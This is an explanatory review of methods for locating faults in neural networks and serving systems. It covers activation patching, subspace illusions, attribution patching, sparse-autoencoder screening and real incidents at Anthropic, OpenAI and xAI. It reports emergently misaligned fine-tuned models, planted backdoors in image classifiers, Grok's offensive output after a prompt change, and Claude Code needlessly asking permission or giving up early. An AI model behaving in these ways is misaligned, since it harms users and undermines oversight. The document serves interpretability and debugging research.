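The values of two neurons, plotted as a point, might always fall within a circle of radius 1 centered at the origin. The point is (1, 0) in the clean run and (0, 1) in the degraded run. Restoring only the first neuron to its clean value gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, about 1.41 from the origin. Each value is ordinary on its own, but the network has never produced the two together.

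In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove that copying single neurons' values between runs must eventually create combinations that don't occur naturally, unless the natural values fill a box aligned with the neuron axes. They also examined three common kinds of intervention in trained models, and all three produced activations that differed from natural ones by more than natural samples differed from each other. They stress that this doesn't make the conclusions of such experiments wrong.

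Often the difference between altered and natural activations is harmless, because the next weights ignore it. It is dangerous when it switches on what researchers call a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is silent for all natural inputs. They built a circuit with three units that answers A when the sum of the units is positive. The third unit is always 0 for natural inputs. Adding the average difference between A and B activations to a class B input raised the sum from 0 to 0.5 and changed the answer to A. For one of the two B inputs, the whole increase came from the third unit, so the test only appeared to show how the circuit recognises A. When the researchers moved the altered activation to the nearest mixture of natural A activations, the effect vanished.

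In an extended version of the circuit, the effect of the altered activation depended on another value in the network. When that value was below 0.75, the circuit gave the answer A. Between 0.75 and 1, it gave an unrelated answer, C, which it would never have given in that range without the intervention. A test using only prompts from the lower range would have missed this.

The risk of creating a state the network never takes depends on what the investigator restores. The sweep for locating a fault avoids this risk because it restores the whole residual stream at every token, which recreates an exact clean state. Restoring a single attention head is riskier because it mixes one clean value with many degraded ones. Using an average as the clean reference is riskier still. Mueller mentions a pair of neurons whose values lie on a circle, so their average is the centre, a state the neurons never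 take. An investigator who has kept only last month's average activations could easily restore a state that never occurred.

Grant and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by training interventions to stay close to natural activations. On artificial data, this cut the distance between altered and natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007, and the interventions still had the intended effect more than 99% of the time. They caution that a smaller distance lowers the risk of activating a hidden pathway but does not eliminate it.

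### The subspace illusion

Learned features usually correspond to directions, which are patterns across the many numbers in an activation. To restore only a feature, an investigator can leave most of the activation alone and change it along one direction v, a list of numbers with length 1:

restored activation = degraded activation + (p_clean − p_degraded) · v

Here p is the activation's projection onto v, meaning how far the activation extends in that direction. Distributed alignment search uses an optimiser to find the v that has the desired effect on the output.

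Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) show in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a direction can change the output through a component that the network was not using for the task. For example, a component might have two numbers as its activation, (4, 0) in the clean run and (0, 0) in the degraded run. Later components don't use the first number, and they add twice the second to the output, but the second is always 0. A fault elsewhere has lowered the output from 5 to 1.

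Neither restoring either number alone nor restoring the whole component changes the output. Now suppose the optimiser chooses the diagonal direction, v = (1, 1)/√2. The projection is 4/√2 in the clean run and 0 in the degraded run, so the restored activation is (2, 2). The second number is now 2, which adds 4 to the output and returns it to 5. The direction therefore has a recovery score of 1, even though the component had nothing to do with the fault. This happens because the direction combines a number that differs between the runs but has no effect on the output with one that affects the output but is the same in both runs.

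Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 small. On the John and Mary task, they searched for a direction that would make the model behave as if the two names had appeared in the opposite order. They measured the share of the logit difference each intervention removed. A value of 0% means no effect, and a value above 100% means the model preferred the other name on average.

| What they copied | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
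|---|---|---|
| The direction found by the optimiser | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The disconnected part of a direction is the part that cannot influence later computation. For the residual stream, the researchers approximated it as the part that does not affect where the name movers attend. If the model really uses a direction, removing the disconnected part should not change the direction's effect. Removing it made little difference in the residual stream but eliminated most of the effect in the MLP. When the researchers replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, they could still find a direction in its activations with a stronger effect than the original one.

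They expect the illusion to be common, though their argument is informal. Many MLP layers sit between two components that communicate through the residual stream. The inner layer of an MLP is typically four times as wide as the stream, which leaves room for one direction that only reflects the message and another that could write it. As an example of the first kind, *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites a pretrained model whose activations reveal the moral framing of a prompt along a direction with no measurable effect on the model's verdicts. It also points out that the altered activation need not be unusually large. In the example above, (2, 2) is shorter than the natural (4, 0), so checking the size of the activation would not expose the illusion.

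Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, dispute the word "illusion". They argue that even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet its technical definition, so the test can reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues would accept. They also attribute the illusions found in practice to how the directions were trained and evaluated in the experiments. The two sides are closer than this suggests, since Atticus Geiger is an author of both the reply and the published version of the original paper.

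The reply has some merit, because parts of a healthy network do sometimes cancel each other out, as with the heads that favour the wrong name. If two directions within one component cancelled, restoring the whole component would do nothing, while restoring one direction would have a large effect on a route the network really uses. In a longer version of their paper, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), Makelov and colleagues themselves call the label "much more tenuous" where MLP layers are part of the circuit. They can defend the label for the John and Mary task because earlier work had shown that the network performs that task mostly with attention heads.

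Whether this result should be called an illusion matters less to someone looking for a fault. If restoring a whole component recovers nothing and restoring one fitted direction recovers a lot, the fitted direction is poor evidence either way that the component's change carried the damage. The illusion can't arise when the investigator copies entire components, because the copied activation contains only values the component really had.

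### Where restoration works and where editing works

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested the natural assumption that the way to repair a model is to change the weights in the layer where restoring an activation recovers the most output. The test used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, already recalled correctly.

For each fact, they used causal tracing to get a recovery score at each layer, restoring the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers at a time and taking the highest score across tokens. They then used ROME, the editing method Meng and colleagues had introduced along with causal tracing. ROME slightly changes the weights of one MLP layer so that the model gives a new answer, in this case a false one. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, ROME should work best at the layers with high scores.

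Hase and colleagues found that a layer's recovery score in GPT-J barely predicted whether editing that layer would succeed. At layer 6, where GPT-J is usually edited, the correlation between the recovery score and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the recovery score raised this to 94.8%. They report similar results with other models, datasets and editing methods.

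ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. With so little variation in success, hardly anything could have correlated strongly with it, and the 94.7% presumably reflects the last layer doing worse than the rest. But the high success rate itself weakens the assumption, because if an edit works at almost any layer, its success at one layer is little evidence that the fact was stored there.

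Makelov and colleagues offer an explanation. They prove that for any restoration along a single direction in an MLP, some ROME-style weight change produces the same output at that token. For 40 pairs of facts in GPT-2 XL, they found directions that switched the model's answer from one fact to the other, in layers where copying the whole MLP activation had almost no effect. The equivalent weight changes worked about as well. An edit can therefore succeed in a layer that doesn't store the fact, through the same mechanism as the illusion. Mueller suggests that redundancy may also be part of the explanation, but doesn't test this.

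Replacing a true answer with a false one is an odd model for repairing a fault. The variant that Hase and colleagues call Fact Forcing is closer to a repair, because it starts from the noisy prompt, on which the model fails, and edits the weights to bring back the correct answer. In this variant, the recovery scores were related to the edit's success but explained only a small part of it, and always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than following the scores. Sun and colleagues' experiments with weight patching suggest the same.

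An investigator who has the clean weights can avoid the question by restoring them. Without them, trying a repair at several layers and comparing the results on new prompts makes more sense than relying on the highest recovery score.

### Checks

Testing every component in both directions roughly doubles the number of runs, from 146 to 290 per prompt for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small. The extra runs let the investigator calculate an interaction effect for each head and see which scores depend heavily on the rest of the network.

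Restoring groups takes many more runs, because the same 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. A common shortcut is to restore the component with the highest score, keep it restored, and look for the best one to add. This fails when the output needs two components at once, because each scores 0 when restored alone. Damaging either one in the clean network does change the output, so damaging can supply a shortlist of components to restore together. If either component is enough, damaging one alone has no effect, but restoring one does. Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, replace the search through separate groups with a continuous optimisation that adjusts many partial interventions at once and then picks a set. They report that it finds more influential sets than earlier methods. Single scores can be a poor guide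 to the joint effect of even two components. On the task with ranges of years, damaging one early MLP layer in GPT-2 small reduced performance by 0.374 and damaging the next reduced it by 0.517, but damaging both reduced it by 1.107, more than the sum of 0.891.

Some problems appear only when the restoration is tested on other prompts. For 22 of the 26 heads in the John and Mary circuit, the effect of restoration had a standard deviation across prompts that was larger than its average. Mueller recommends finding components with varied data and checking them on a separate set that differs in controlled ways. For a fault, that could mean restoring the same components on prompts with another topic or format. Grant and colleagues add that researchers should report how far their interventions move activations from natural ones, since no set of prompts can cover every context.

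Random controls show how much recovery the procedure produces by itself. Investigators compare a group of heads with random groups of the same size from the same layers, as in the experiments on emergent misalignment. A fitted direction needs a stricter control because it was optimised to recover the output. The investigator can restore the whole component for comparison, then replace its weights with random ones and fit a new direction in the same way. If the new direction recovers as much output as the old one, the recovery came from the fitting and is not evidence about the trained weights.

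## How often the two kinds of evidence agree

Nobody seems to have measured how often correlational signals and interventions agree in general, but researchers have ranked the same components by both methods in several networks. In one network the two rankings were negatively correlated. In another, the feature with the strongest causal effect ranked tenth out of 2.1 million on the correlational measure. Most of these networks were healthy or deliberately misaligned, so they give only indirect evidence about accidental faults.

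### Selective neurons and readable information

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether the neurons that respond mainly to one class of image are the ones an image classifier depends on. They measured selectivity as

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is a neuron's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average for all other classes. A neuron that averages 8 for dogs and 2 for everything else scores 0.6. They then ablated each neuron by holding it at zero and measured how much the network's loss rose on test images.

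In a small network trained on MNIST digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and the damage from ablation was 0.095. In a network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, where the ablated components were whole groups of neurons called feature maps, it was −0.428. Ranking components by selectivity would therefore have predicted the damage little better than guessing in the first network and worse than guessing in the second.

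A reply the same year, *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), confirmed that ablating one neuron barely changes accuracy averaged over all classes, but found large losses in particular classes. For example, ablating a unit that responded to beds badly damaged the recognition of bed-related scenes. An average can easily hide such a loss, since a classifier with 100 equally common classes that loses 50 percentage points of accuracy on one of them loses only half a point overall. An investigator therefore needs to measure an intervention's effect on the kind of output that got worse, not on general quality.

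Redundancy is another reason for the disagreement. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out that ablating one neuron can mislead when others carry the same information, and that selectivity looked beneficial when researchers ablated many neurons together. Leavitt and Morcos avoided the problem by penalising selectivity during training. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), their networks did not need selective neurons, and in some cases learning selectivity worsened performance.

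Language models show a similar gap between information that a probe can read and information that the model uses. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues removed properties such as part of speech from the internal representations of BERT, an early language model, and measured the effect on its word predictions. How well a probe could read a property did not correlate with how much the model's predictions depended on it.

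*Probing via Prompting* (2022) reached the same conclusion with GPT-2. For each linguistic property, it removed the 96 of the model's 144 attention heads most essential to that property and measured the rise in the model's loss on ordinary text. Removing the same number of heads each time makes the properties comparable, but removing two thirds of the heads also removes other information, so the paper treats the result only as a guide to relative importance.

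### Screening by activation change

The best evidence for correlational screening comes from *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). The researchers produced emergent misalignment in GPT-4o by fine-tuning it on insecure code or on bad advice in areas such as health and car maintenance. To find the cause, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned features from a large dictionary. They applied it to the residual stream at GPT-4o's middle layer. It had 2.1 million features, of which 64 were active at each token.

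Their method has two steps:

1. Record each feature's average activation on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning. Rank the features by how much they increased and keep the top 1,000.
2. Steer with each of the 1,000, which means adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the residual stream at every token, and measure how often the answers become misaligned.

The researchers first steered the original model at one fixed strength and kept the 40 features that caused the most misalignment. They then tried 15 strengths for each of the 40 and used the highest that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent. Subtracting the ten strongest features could also reduce misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

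The feature with the strongest steering effect ranked tenth by activation change. Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature because it responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. The next three, all related to sarcasm, ranked 89th, 31st and 55th. The other six ranked between 249th and 573rd. Four of the ten were therefore in the first hundred, where we would expect one if rank within the top 1,000 were unrelated to steering strength.

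They also found a plausible reason for the agreement. Activating the toxic persona feature in the original model lowered the model's loss on the bad-advice datasets, so training on those datasets would reward the model for activating it. The same feature would then both become more active during fine-tuning and make the answers more malicious.

The correlational signal, a rise in the toxic persona feature, appeared when only 5% of the training examples were bad and the misalignment score was still 0%. Misalignment became visible at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code. In the main comparison, the size of the feature's rise perfectly separated the misaligned fine-tuned models from the aligned ones.

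However, the ranking depended on the prompts. When Wang and colleagues ranked features on the fine-tuning examples instead of the test prompts, the four strongest features stayed in the top 100, but two of the other six dropped out of the top 1,000. They also describe their case as relatively easy, because they already knew about the misbehaviour, could reproduce it at will, and were comparing models before and after a short, narrow fine-tune. Longer training on varied data would change many more features for unrelated reasons.

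In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* applied the same screen to the features whose activation had decreased most. Again, the top-ranked feature by correlation was also the most effective in the intervention. This feature, which is normally active at the start of the assistant's replies, was the best at undoing the misalignment, and boosting it brought both misaligned and incoherent answers below 1% in every misaligned model. But only three of the ten best features ranked in the first hundred, and one ranked 950th. Since that feature was so close to the cutoff, there may well be other strong ones beyond it.

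For many of these ten features, suppressing the feature in the original model caused little misalignment. The result again depended on the direction of the test, as it did with restoring and damaging components.

Steering is an intervention, but it differs from restoring a clean state because the investigator chooses the size of the change, which can be far outside the feature's normal range. In restoration, the feature's own values in the clean and degraded runs determine the size. A feature that fine-tuning never changed would have a restoration effect of zero but could still steer the model strongly. Steering therefore shows that a feature can produce or suppress the behaviour, but not how much of the damage came from the feature's change.

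### Estimating an intervention from a gradient

An investigator can also estimate the effect of an intervention without performing it. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching* (2022), replaced activation restoration with the first-order estimate

estimated gain ≈ (clean activation − degraded activation) · gradient

The gradient is the rate at which the output measure changes when the activation changes slightly in the degraded run. The first factor is a correlational signal, and multiplying it by the gradient discards differences that do not affect the output.

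In the four-component network, the estimate is exact because the output depends linearly on every component:

| Component | Change | Gradient | Estimated gain | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

C changed most but has no gradient, and D has a gradient but did not change, so the estimate for both is 0.

The method needs two forward passes, one for each run, and one backward pass to compute every gradient at once. Nanda estimates that this is about 30,000 times faster than restoring each attention head at each token of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL. He found that it works reasonably well for small activations, such as the output of one head, but badly for large ones, such as the whole residual stream. He recommends using it to generate hypotheses and to choose which components to actually restore.

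### OpenAI's side-by-side comparison

Dupré la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, compared this kind of estimate directly with activation change. They revisited the two-step method that Dupré la Tour had helped develop, because its first step might discard the features that cause the behaviour.

Their first model had been fine-tuned on inaccurate health information. They collected 35 pairs of answers, one misaligned and one acceptable, from prompts that sometimes produced one kind and sometimes the other. For each feature, they estimated how much less likely each answer would become if the feature were set to its average value over a large set of prompts. They subtracted the estimate for the acceptable answer from the estimate for the misaligned one, then averaged the differences over the pairs. The 100 features with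 the largest averages made up one list. The other list held the 100 features whose activation differed most between the misaligned model and a separate aligned model.

They then steered with every feature on both lists and had GPT-5 grade the answers. The attribution list contained more features that could steer the misaligned model away from misalignment, or the aligned model towards it, and its features had a larger average effect. Using 148 pairs of answers, they got the same result for a second model, which sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't have.

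The same feature ranked first by attribution in both cases. It also steered more strongly towards each behaviour than any other feature on either list, increasing misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" feature because it responds to angry political argument and answers steered with it become aggressive and extreme. Since it strongly affects two quite different behaviours, it may control extreme content in general. If so, its steering effect would be weak evidence that either fault began with this feature.

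This is good evidence that a causal estimate makes a better shortlist for steering, as Dupre la Tour and Mossing expected. It is less clear how much of the advantage comes from the gradient, because the lists also used different comparisons. The attribution list compared two answers from a single model, and the other list compared two models. Both answers in a pair followed the same prompt, and the attribution scores covered only the prompt's tokens. The activations at those tokens are identical, so a search for activation differences there would have found nothing, and the difference between the scores came entirely from the gradients.

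Testing with steering also favors attribution over activation change, because attribution and steering both measure influence on the output. Finding out what fine-tuning altered still requires comparing the models. But attribution needs only the faulty model, so it can be used when nobody has kept a clean reference.

### False negatives and the AtP* corrections

An investigator can catch a false positive in a gradient-based shortlist by performing the real intervention, but a component whose effect is wrongly estimated as near zero is left off the shortlist and never tested. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found two common causes of these false negatives in Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters.

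The first is saturation. An attention head compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier one, then converts the scores into shares of attention. Suppose a head divides its attention between two tokens, and a fault has changed the correct token's score minus the other's from 4 to −4. The correct token's share of attention falls from 98.2% to 1.8%. At −4, small changes in the difference barely affect that share. The gradient there is about 0.018, so the estimated effect of restoring the difference is 8 × 0.018, or roughly 14 percentage points, while the actual effect is 96 points.

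The second is cancellation. A component can affect the output both directly and through later components, and these effects can nearly cancel. If the direct effect is +10 and the indirect effect is −9, the total is 1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, as −9.9, the estimated total is 0.1, a tenth of the true value.

Kramár and colleagues correct for both problems in a version they call AtP*. For queries and keys, they recompute the attention shares exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the network. This takes less compute than two extra forward passes. For cancellation, they repeat the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the sizes of the estimates. Blocking a layer that carries the indirect effect keeps it from cancelling the direct effect.

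AtP and AtP* both found the most important components with far fewer runs than the alternatives, and AtP* missed fewer of them. Most of the experiments measured damage to a clean run, and only preliminary tests measured the restoration of a corrupted one. A badly degraded run might also have more saturated attention than the healthy models had, which would make AtP less reliable for locating faults.

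Neither correction works when the output needs two components together. If y = b₁ · b₂ and a fault has set both to 0, the gradient for each is 0 because the other is 0. The estimate agrees with the recovery score, but neither identifies the pair.

### Choosing neurons to repair

If a causal ranking finds better places to repair than other rankings do, that is practical evidence in its favour. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Causality-Based Neural Network Repair*, tested this with a method called CARE. For each hidden neuron x, CARE sets the neuron to a value β, runs the network on many sampled inputs, and averages the amount of misbehaviour y:

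causal attribution = E[y | do(x = β)]

It then takes the top 10% of neurons and searches for small changes to their weights that reduce the misbehaviour while preserving accuracy. It needs only a measure of the misbehaviour, not a clean copy of the network.

They applied CARE to nine networks. Three made predictions about people, such as their income, and treated groups differently by race, age or gender. Three were image classifiers with a planted backdoor, so that a white square in the image triggered a chosen wrong answer. The last three were aircraft collision-avoidance networks that broke a safety rule on some inputs. For comparison, they ran the same search on neurons chosen by gradient, on neurons chosen at random, and on all the weights. Averaged over the tests in each group, the results were:

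| Weights adjusted | Unfairness removed | Accuracy lost in fairness tests (points) | Backdoor success removed | Safety violations removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARE's top neurons | 62% | 1.5 | 99% | 100% |
| Top neurons by gradient | 74% | 17.8 | 27% | 36% |
| Random neurons | 74% | 11.8 | 6% | 24% |
| All weights | 68% | 20.1 | 36% | 74% |

CARE's advantage is clearest for backdoors. In the fairness tests, changing random neurons reduced unfairness more than changing the neurons CARE chose, but it also greatly reduced accuracy. A network that gives everybody the same answer is perfectly fair in this sense, so damaging a network can look like a repair unless someone also measures its accuracy. The search over all the weights had the same time limit as CARE and did not finish, so that row is a weak comparison.

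The comparison with gradient-based localisation in *Causality-Based Neural Network Repair* is between two causal measures, one local and one based on larger changes, so the paper's description of the gradient-based method as correlational is misleading. The paper comes closest to testing against a correlational method when it compares CARE with Usman and colleagues' NNrepair, which flags neurons with unusual activation patterns. On two image classifiers, CARE cut the success of backdoor attacks by 99.9%, compared with 19.3% for NNrepair, and lost less accuracy. But NNrepair also works on one layer at a time and uses a different procedure to find new weights, so its choice of neurons may explain only part of the gap.

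### The cost of testing every feature

CARE took two minutes to rank the 139 neurons in a network. Testing a dictionary of 2 million features would take about 2.8 years if each test involved steering with the feature and generating one answer to each of 44 prompts, one at a time, at one second per answer.

| Features tested | Answers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000,000 | 88,000,000 | 2.8 years |
| 1,000 | 44,000 | 12 hours |
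| 100 | 4,400 | 73 minutes |

Screening to 100 features cuts the work by a factor of 20,000. The screen itself takes only 88 runs, which record activations for 44 prompts in each of two models. More hardware would shorten the times in every row by the same factor, and trying several steering strengths would lengthen them.

Testing every feature takes much less computation with restoration, because a feature that is inactive in both runs has nothing to restore. Kramár and colleagues make a similar point about sparse autoencoders. With 64 active features per token, a text of 200 tokens can activate at most 12,800 features in each run, or 25,600 across both. Restoring each one separately would take at most 25,600 runs, about 1.3% of the number needed to test all 2 million. Each run would also be a single pass through fixed text, with no answer to generate, so an investigator could reasonably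 skip the screen for a few important failures.

In larger searches, screening features by average activation change can miss a feature that changes at one decisive token and hardly anywhere else, or one that rises on some prompts and falls on others. It also ranks features with small changes but large effects too low. For example, restoring a feature that changes by 0.1 and has a gradient of 50 gains about 5 points on the output measure. Restoring one that changes by 10 and has a gradient of 0.1 gains only about 1 point, yet that feature ranks far higher by activation change. Attribution would rank these two correctly but can miss features because of saturation or cancellation. No ranking can include a feature that the autoencoder never learned, or a fault whose effects bypass the layer it reads.

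Testing a random sample of the discarded features gives some idea of what the shortlist missed. Dupre la Tour and Mossing steered with random features to establish the usual range of effects, a useful baseline for judging the shortlist. Showing that nothing important was left out is much harder. If 300 randomly chosen features all had negligible effects, an investigator could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the discarded features had strong effects. In a dictionary of 2 million, nearly 20,000 discarded features could still have strong effects. Lowering that limit to ten features would take about 600,000 tests.

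Kramár and colleagues get more information from each run by intervening on large random subsets of the components that the screen ranked low. They compare the average effect of subsets that contain a given component with that of subsets that don't, and use the difference to set a statistical limit on how large any missed effect could be. The calculation assumes that the effects of separate components are roughly additive, so strong interactions could make the limit too low.

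## Faults in the system that serves the network

A network with correct weights can still give bad answers, because the system that serves it also affects what the user receives. A product such as a chat app adds a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's text) and settings such as how long the model should reason. A router then picks a server. Compiled code on that server's chips computes a probability for each possible next token, and sampling code picks one. An operator can change any of these while leaving the rest alone, so an investigator can treat each one like a component of the network and ask whether it made the output worse or merely changed at the same time.

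xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, faced this question about a prompt. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, an update in July 2025 brought outdated instructions back into Grok's system and stayed live for 16 hours. The timing pointed to the update as a whole. To find the responsible lines, xAI ran ablations and other experiments, and its statement, which Willison (2025) reproduces, blames three of them. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct.

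Routing can change which model produces the answer. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how Anthropic's apps passed certain flagged prompts from Claude Fable 5 to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. The coding tool Claude Code recorded the switch only in a separate log event. Anthropic intended this, so it was not a fault, but an evaluator who missed the log event could mistake the switch for a decline in Fable 5's performance.

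### Three bugs in August and September 2025

Anthropic runs its Claude models (Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, from largest to smallest) on three kinds of chip, including Google's TPUs. In early August 2025, users began to complain that answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the complaints to three overlapping bugs.

| Fault | Began | Known extent | Reversal |
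|---|---|---|---|
| The router sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts | 5 August | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour | Fix from 4 September |
| Misconfigured TPU servers made unlikely tokens probable | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4; no share stated | Rollback on 2 September |
| A compiler bug disrupted token selection on TPUs | 25 or 26 August (Anthropic gives both) | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4; no share stated | Rollbacks from 4 September |

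During the routing fault, about 30% of the people who used Claude Code had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. On Amazon's Bedrock service, misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests. Because routing was "sticky", someone whose first request went to the wrong kind of server would probably have the next one sent there too. Some customers therefore saw repeated failures while others saw none.

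Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, the day of a routine load-balancing change, but Anthropic did not immediately connect the two. Even if it had, the correlation would have revealed only part of the cause. The change increased the number of requests affected by a routing error that had existed since 5 August. Undoing the change would presumably have returned the share of misrouted requests to about 0.8%, which might have reduced complaints without fixing the error.

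Anthropic's benchmarks did not help engineers locate the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also limited which conversations the engineers could read, so they had few degraded runs to examine.

The compiler bug's history goes back to December 2024, when engineers noticed that their TPU code sometimes dropped the most probable token. If a network gives the right token a probability of 90% and two wrong tokens 6% and 4%, dropping the first leaves only wrong tokens to choose from, even though the network's prediction was correct. The engineers added a workaround. They later found that some steps used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit, so the steps could give different results for which token was most probable.

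In August they fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround. But the workaround had also been hiding a bug in approximate top-k, a fast method of finding the most probable tokens. The method sometimes returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

Rolling back the August change therefore restored the workaround but left the compiler bug in place. Like component E in the small network, the workaround compensated for a fault elsewhere. Comparing the system before and after the August deployment would have identified the new sampling code but missed the compiler bug, which was present both times. Engineers isolated that bug with a short program that gave wrong results on TPUs and correct ones on ordinary processors. Anthropic then switched to an exact version of top-k.

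The evidence is weaker for the other models. Anthropic rolled back the change for Opus 3 because user reports were consistent with the bug, and for Sonnet 4 as a precaution after failing to reproduce it. On 9 September, Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), listed two issues as resolved. Three days later Anthropic added that the second had also affected Opus 3, so better answers from one model had not shown that the others were free of the fault.

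### Three product changes in spring 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* covers a second round of complaints, about Claude Code and two related products. People who called the models directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected, which is good evidence that neither the weights nor the servers running them caused the problems.

| Change | Live | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
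| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Less reasoning, and users found the tool less intelligent |
| Old reasoning deleted when a session resumed after an idle hour | 26 March to 10 April | A bug repeated the deletion every turn, so Claude became forgetful |
| Length limits added to the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | A 3% drop on one evaluation |

The first two affected Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, and the third also affected the new Opus 4.7. Anthropic does not say what share of traffic any of them affected. It is debatable whether the first was a fault, because Anthropic chose the setting deliberately after its tests had shown slightly lower intelligence at medium effort, though it later called the choice a mistake.

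Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chipmaker AMD, had meanwhile looked for the cause in usage logs. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), she analysed 6,852 session files and found that Claude Code was reasoning less and had shifted from researching code before editing it to editing first. TechRadar reports that incidents such as giving up early or asking for needless permission rose from zero in early March to around ten a day. The timing is consistent with the change in reasoning effort, but also with anything else that changed in early March.

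One such change affected how reasoning was measured. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny on the forum Hacker News, said that a new setting hid Claude's reasoning from the interface and left it out of transcripts stored on users' machines, but did not affect the reasoning itself. If so, the setting made reasoning appear to shrink in the logs but did not cause any real decline.

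The March change, however, came too late to explain the 67% fall in reasoning depth that Laurenzo's analysis dated to before the end of February. Cherny also mentioned that on 9 February Opus 4.6 had begun setting its own reasoning length, but Anthropic did not list this among the three causes it later gave.

Anthropic's engineers had trouble reproducing the deletion bug because it appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour and because two unrelated experiments interfered. One of them, a change in how the tool displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so even tests of the public version missed it. The engineers took over a week to find and confirm the cause.

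The length limits had passed several weeks of internal testing. During the investigation, engineers used a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the system prompt to measure each line's effect. One evaluation showed the 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. This is the clearest causal test in either incident. It also separated the prompt's effect from that of Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released on the same day as the length limits.

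The size of the effect is less certain. A drop on one evaluation out of many could be chance, although finding it in two models makes that less likely. Anthropic also says that the line caused harm in combination with other prompt changes, so its effect might be larger or smaller in a different prompt. Small drops are also hard to detect. If a model normally completes 70% of tasks, reliably detecting a fall to 67% takes about 3,800 tasks under each prompt, or fewer if both prompts are tested on the same tasks.

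### Rollback as restoration

In a rollback, the operator puts back an earlier version of part of the serving system and lets the rest run as usual. This restores a clean state at the system level, and the recovery score applies in the same way. A successful rollback can bypass the source of the fault, as happened with the compiler bug and when B's activation was restored in the small network.

A rollback often reverses several changes together. Suppose changes X and Y went live on the same day and accuracy fell from 80% to 60%. Three different explanations predict these results:

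| Configuration | X alone is harmful | Each costs 10 points | Only the combination is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both live | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| X reverted | 80% | 70% | 80% |
| Y reverted | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| Both reverted | 80% | 80% | 80% |

An operator who reverts both changes sees only the first and last rows, which are the same under every explanation. Reverting X alone is more informative, and testing all four configurations distinguishes the three explanations.

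OpenAI faced this problem on a larger scale when users complained about Codex, its coding agent. In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, Tibo (2025) reports that engineers removed more than 60 feature flags, which are switches for optional pieces of code. This was a reasonable way to simplify the system, but if Codex had then improved, engineers could not have told from that alone which flag was responsible.

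InfoQ describes a workaround by a Claude Code user who reported that the length limits were still in the system prompt after Anthropic had announced their removal. The user wrote a script to counter five kinds of failure, and the answers improved. Because the script countered several things at once and there was no comparison group, the improvement doesn't confirm that the length limits had lowered quality, as InfoQ takes it to. If the user was right about the prompt, the more important lesson is that operators have to check that a rollback took effect.

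Quality can also recover after a rollback because the traffic has changed. Suppose hard requests fail 20% of the time and easy ones 5%, whichever configuration handles them. If half the requests are hard on Friday and a fifth are hard on Saturday, the failure rate falls from 12.5% to 8%. An operator who rolled back a harmless change on Friday night would see the failure rate fall by about a third. Anthropic's rollback of 2 September 2025 came on the Tuesday after a US holiday weekend, when the mix of requests may well have been changing.

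Changing the test has a similar effect. In 2026 a benchmark's operators announced that Opus 4.6 had lost 15 percentage points of accuracy within a week. According to BeInCrypto, the computer scientist Paul Calcraft pointed out that the first test used six tasks and the second used 30. On the six shared tasks, the score fell only from 87.6% to 85.4%.

### Random assignment

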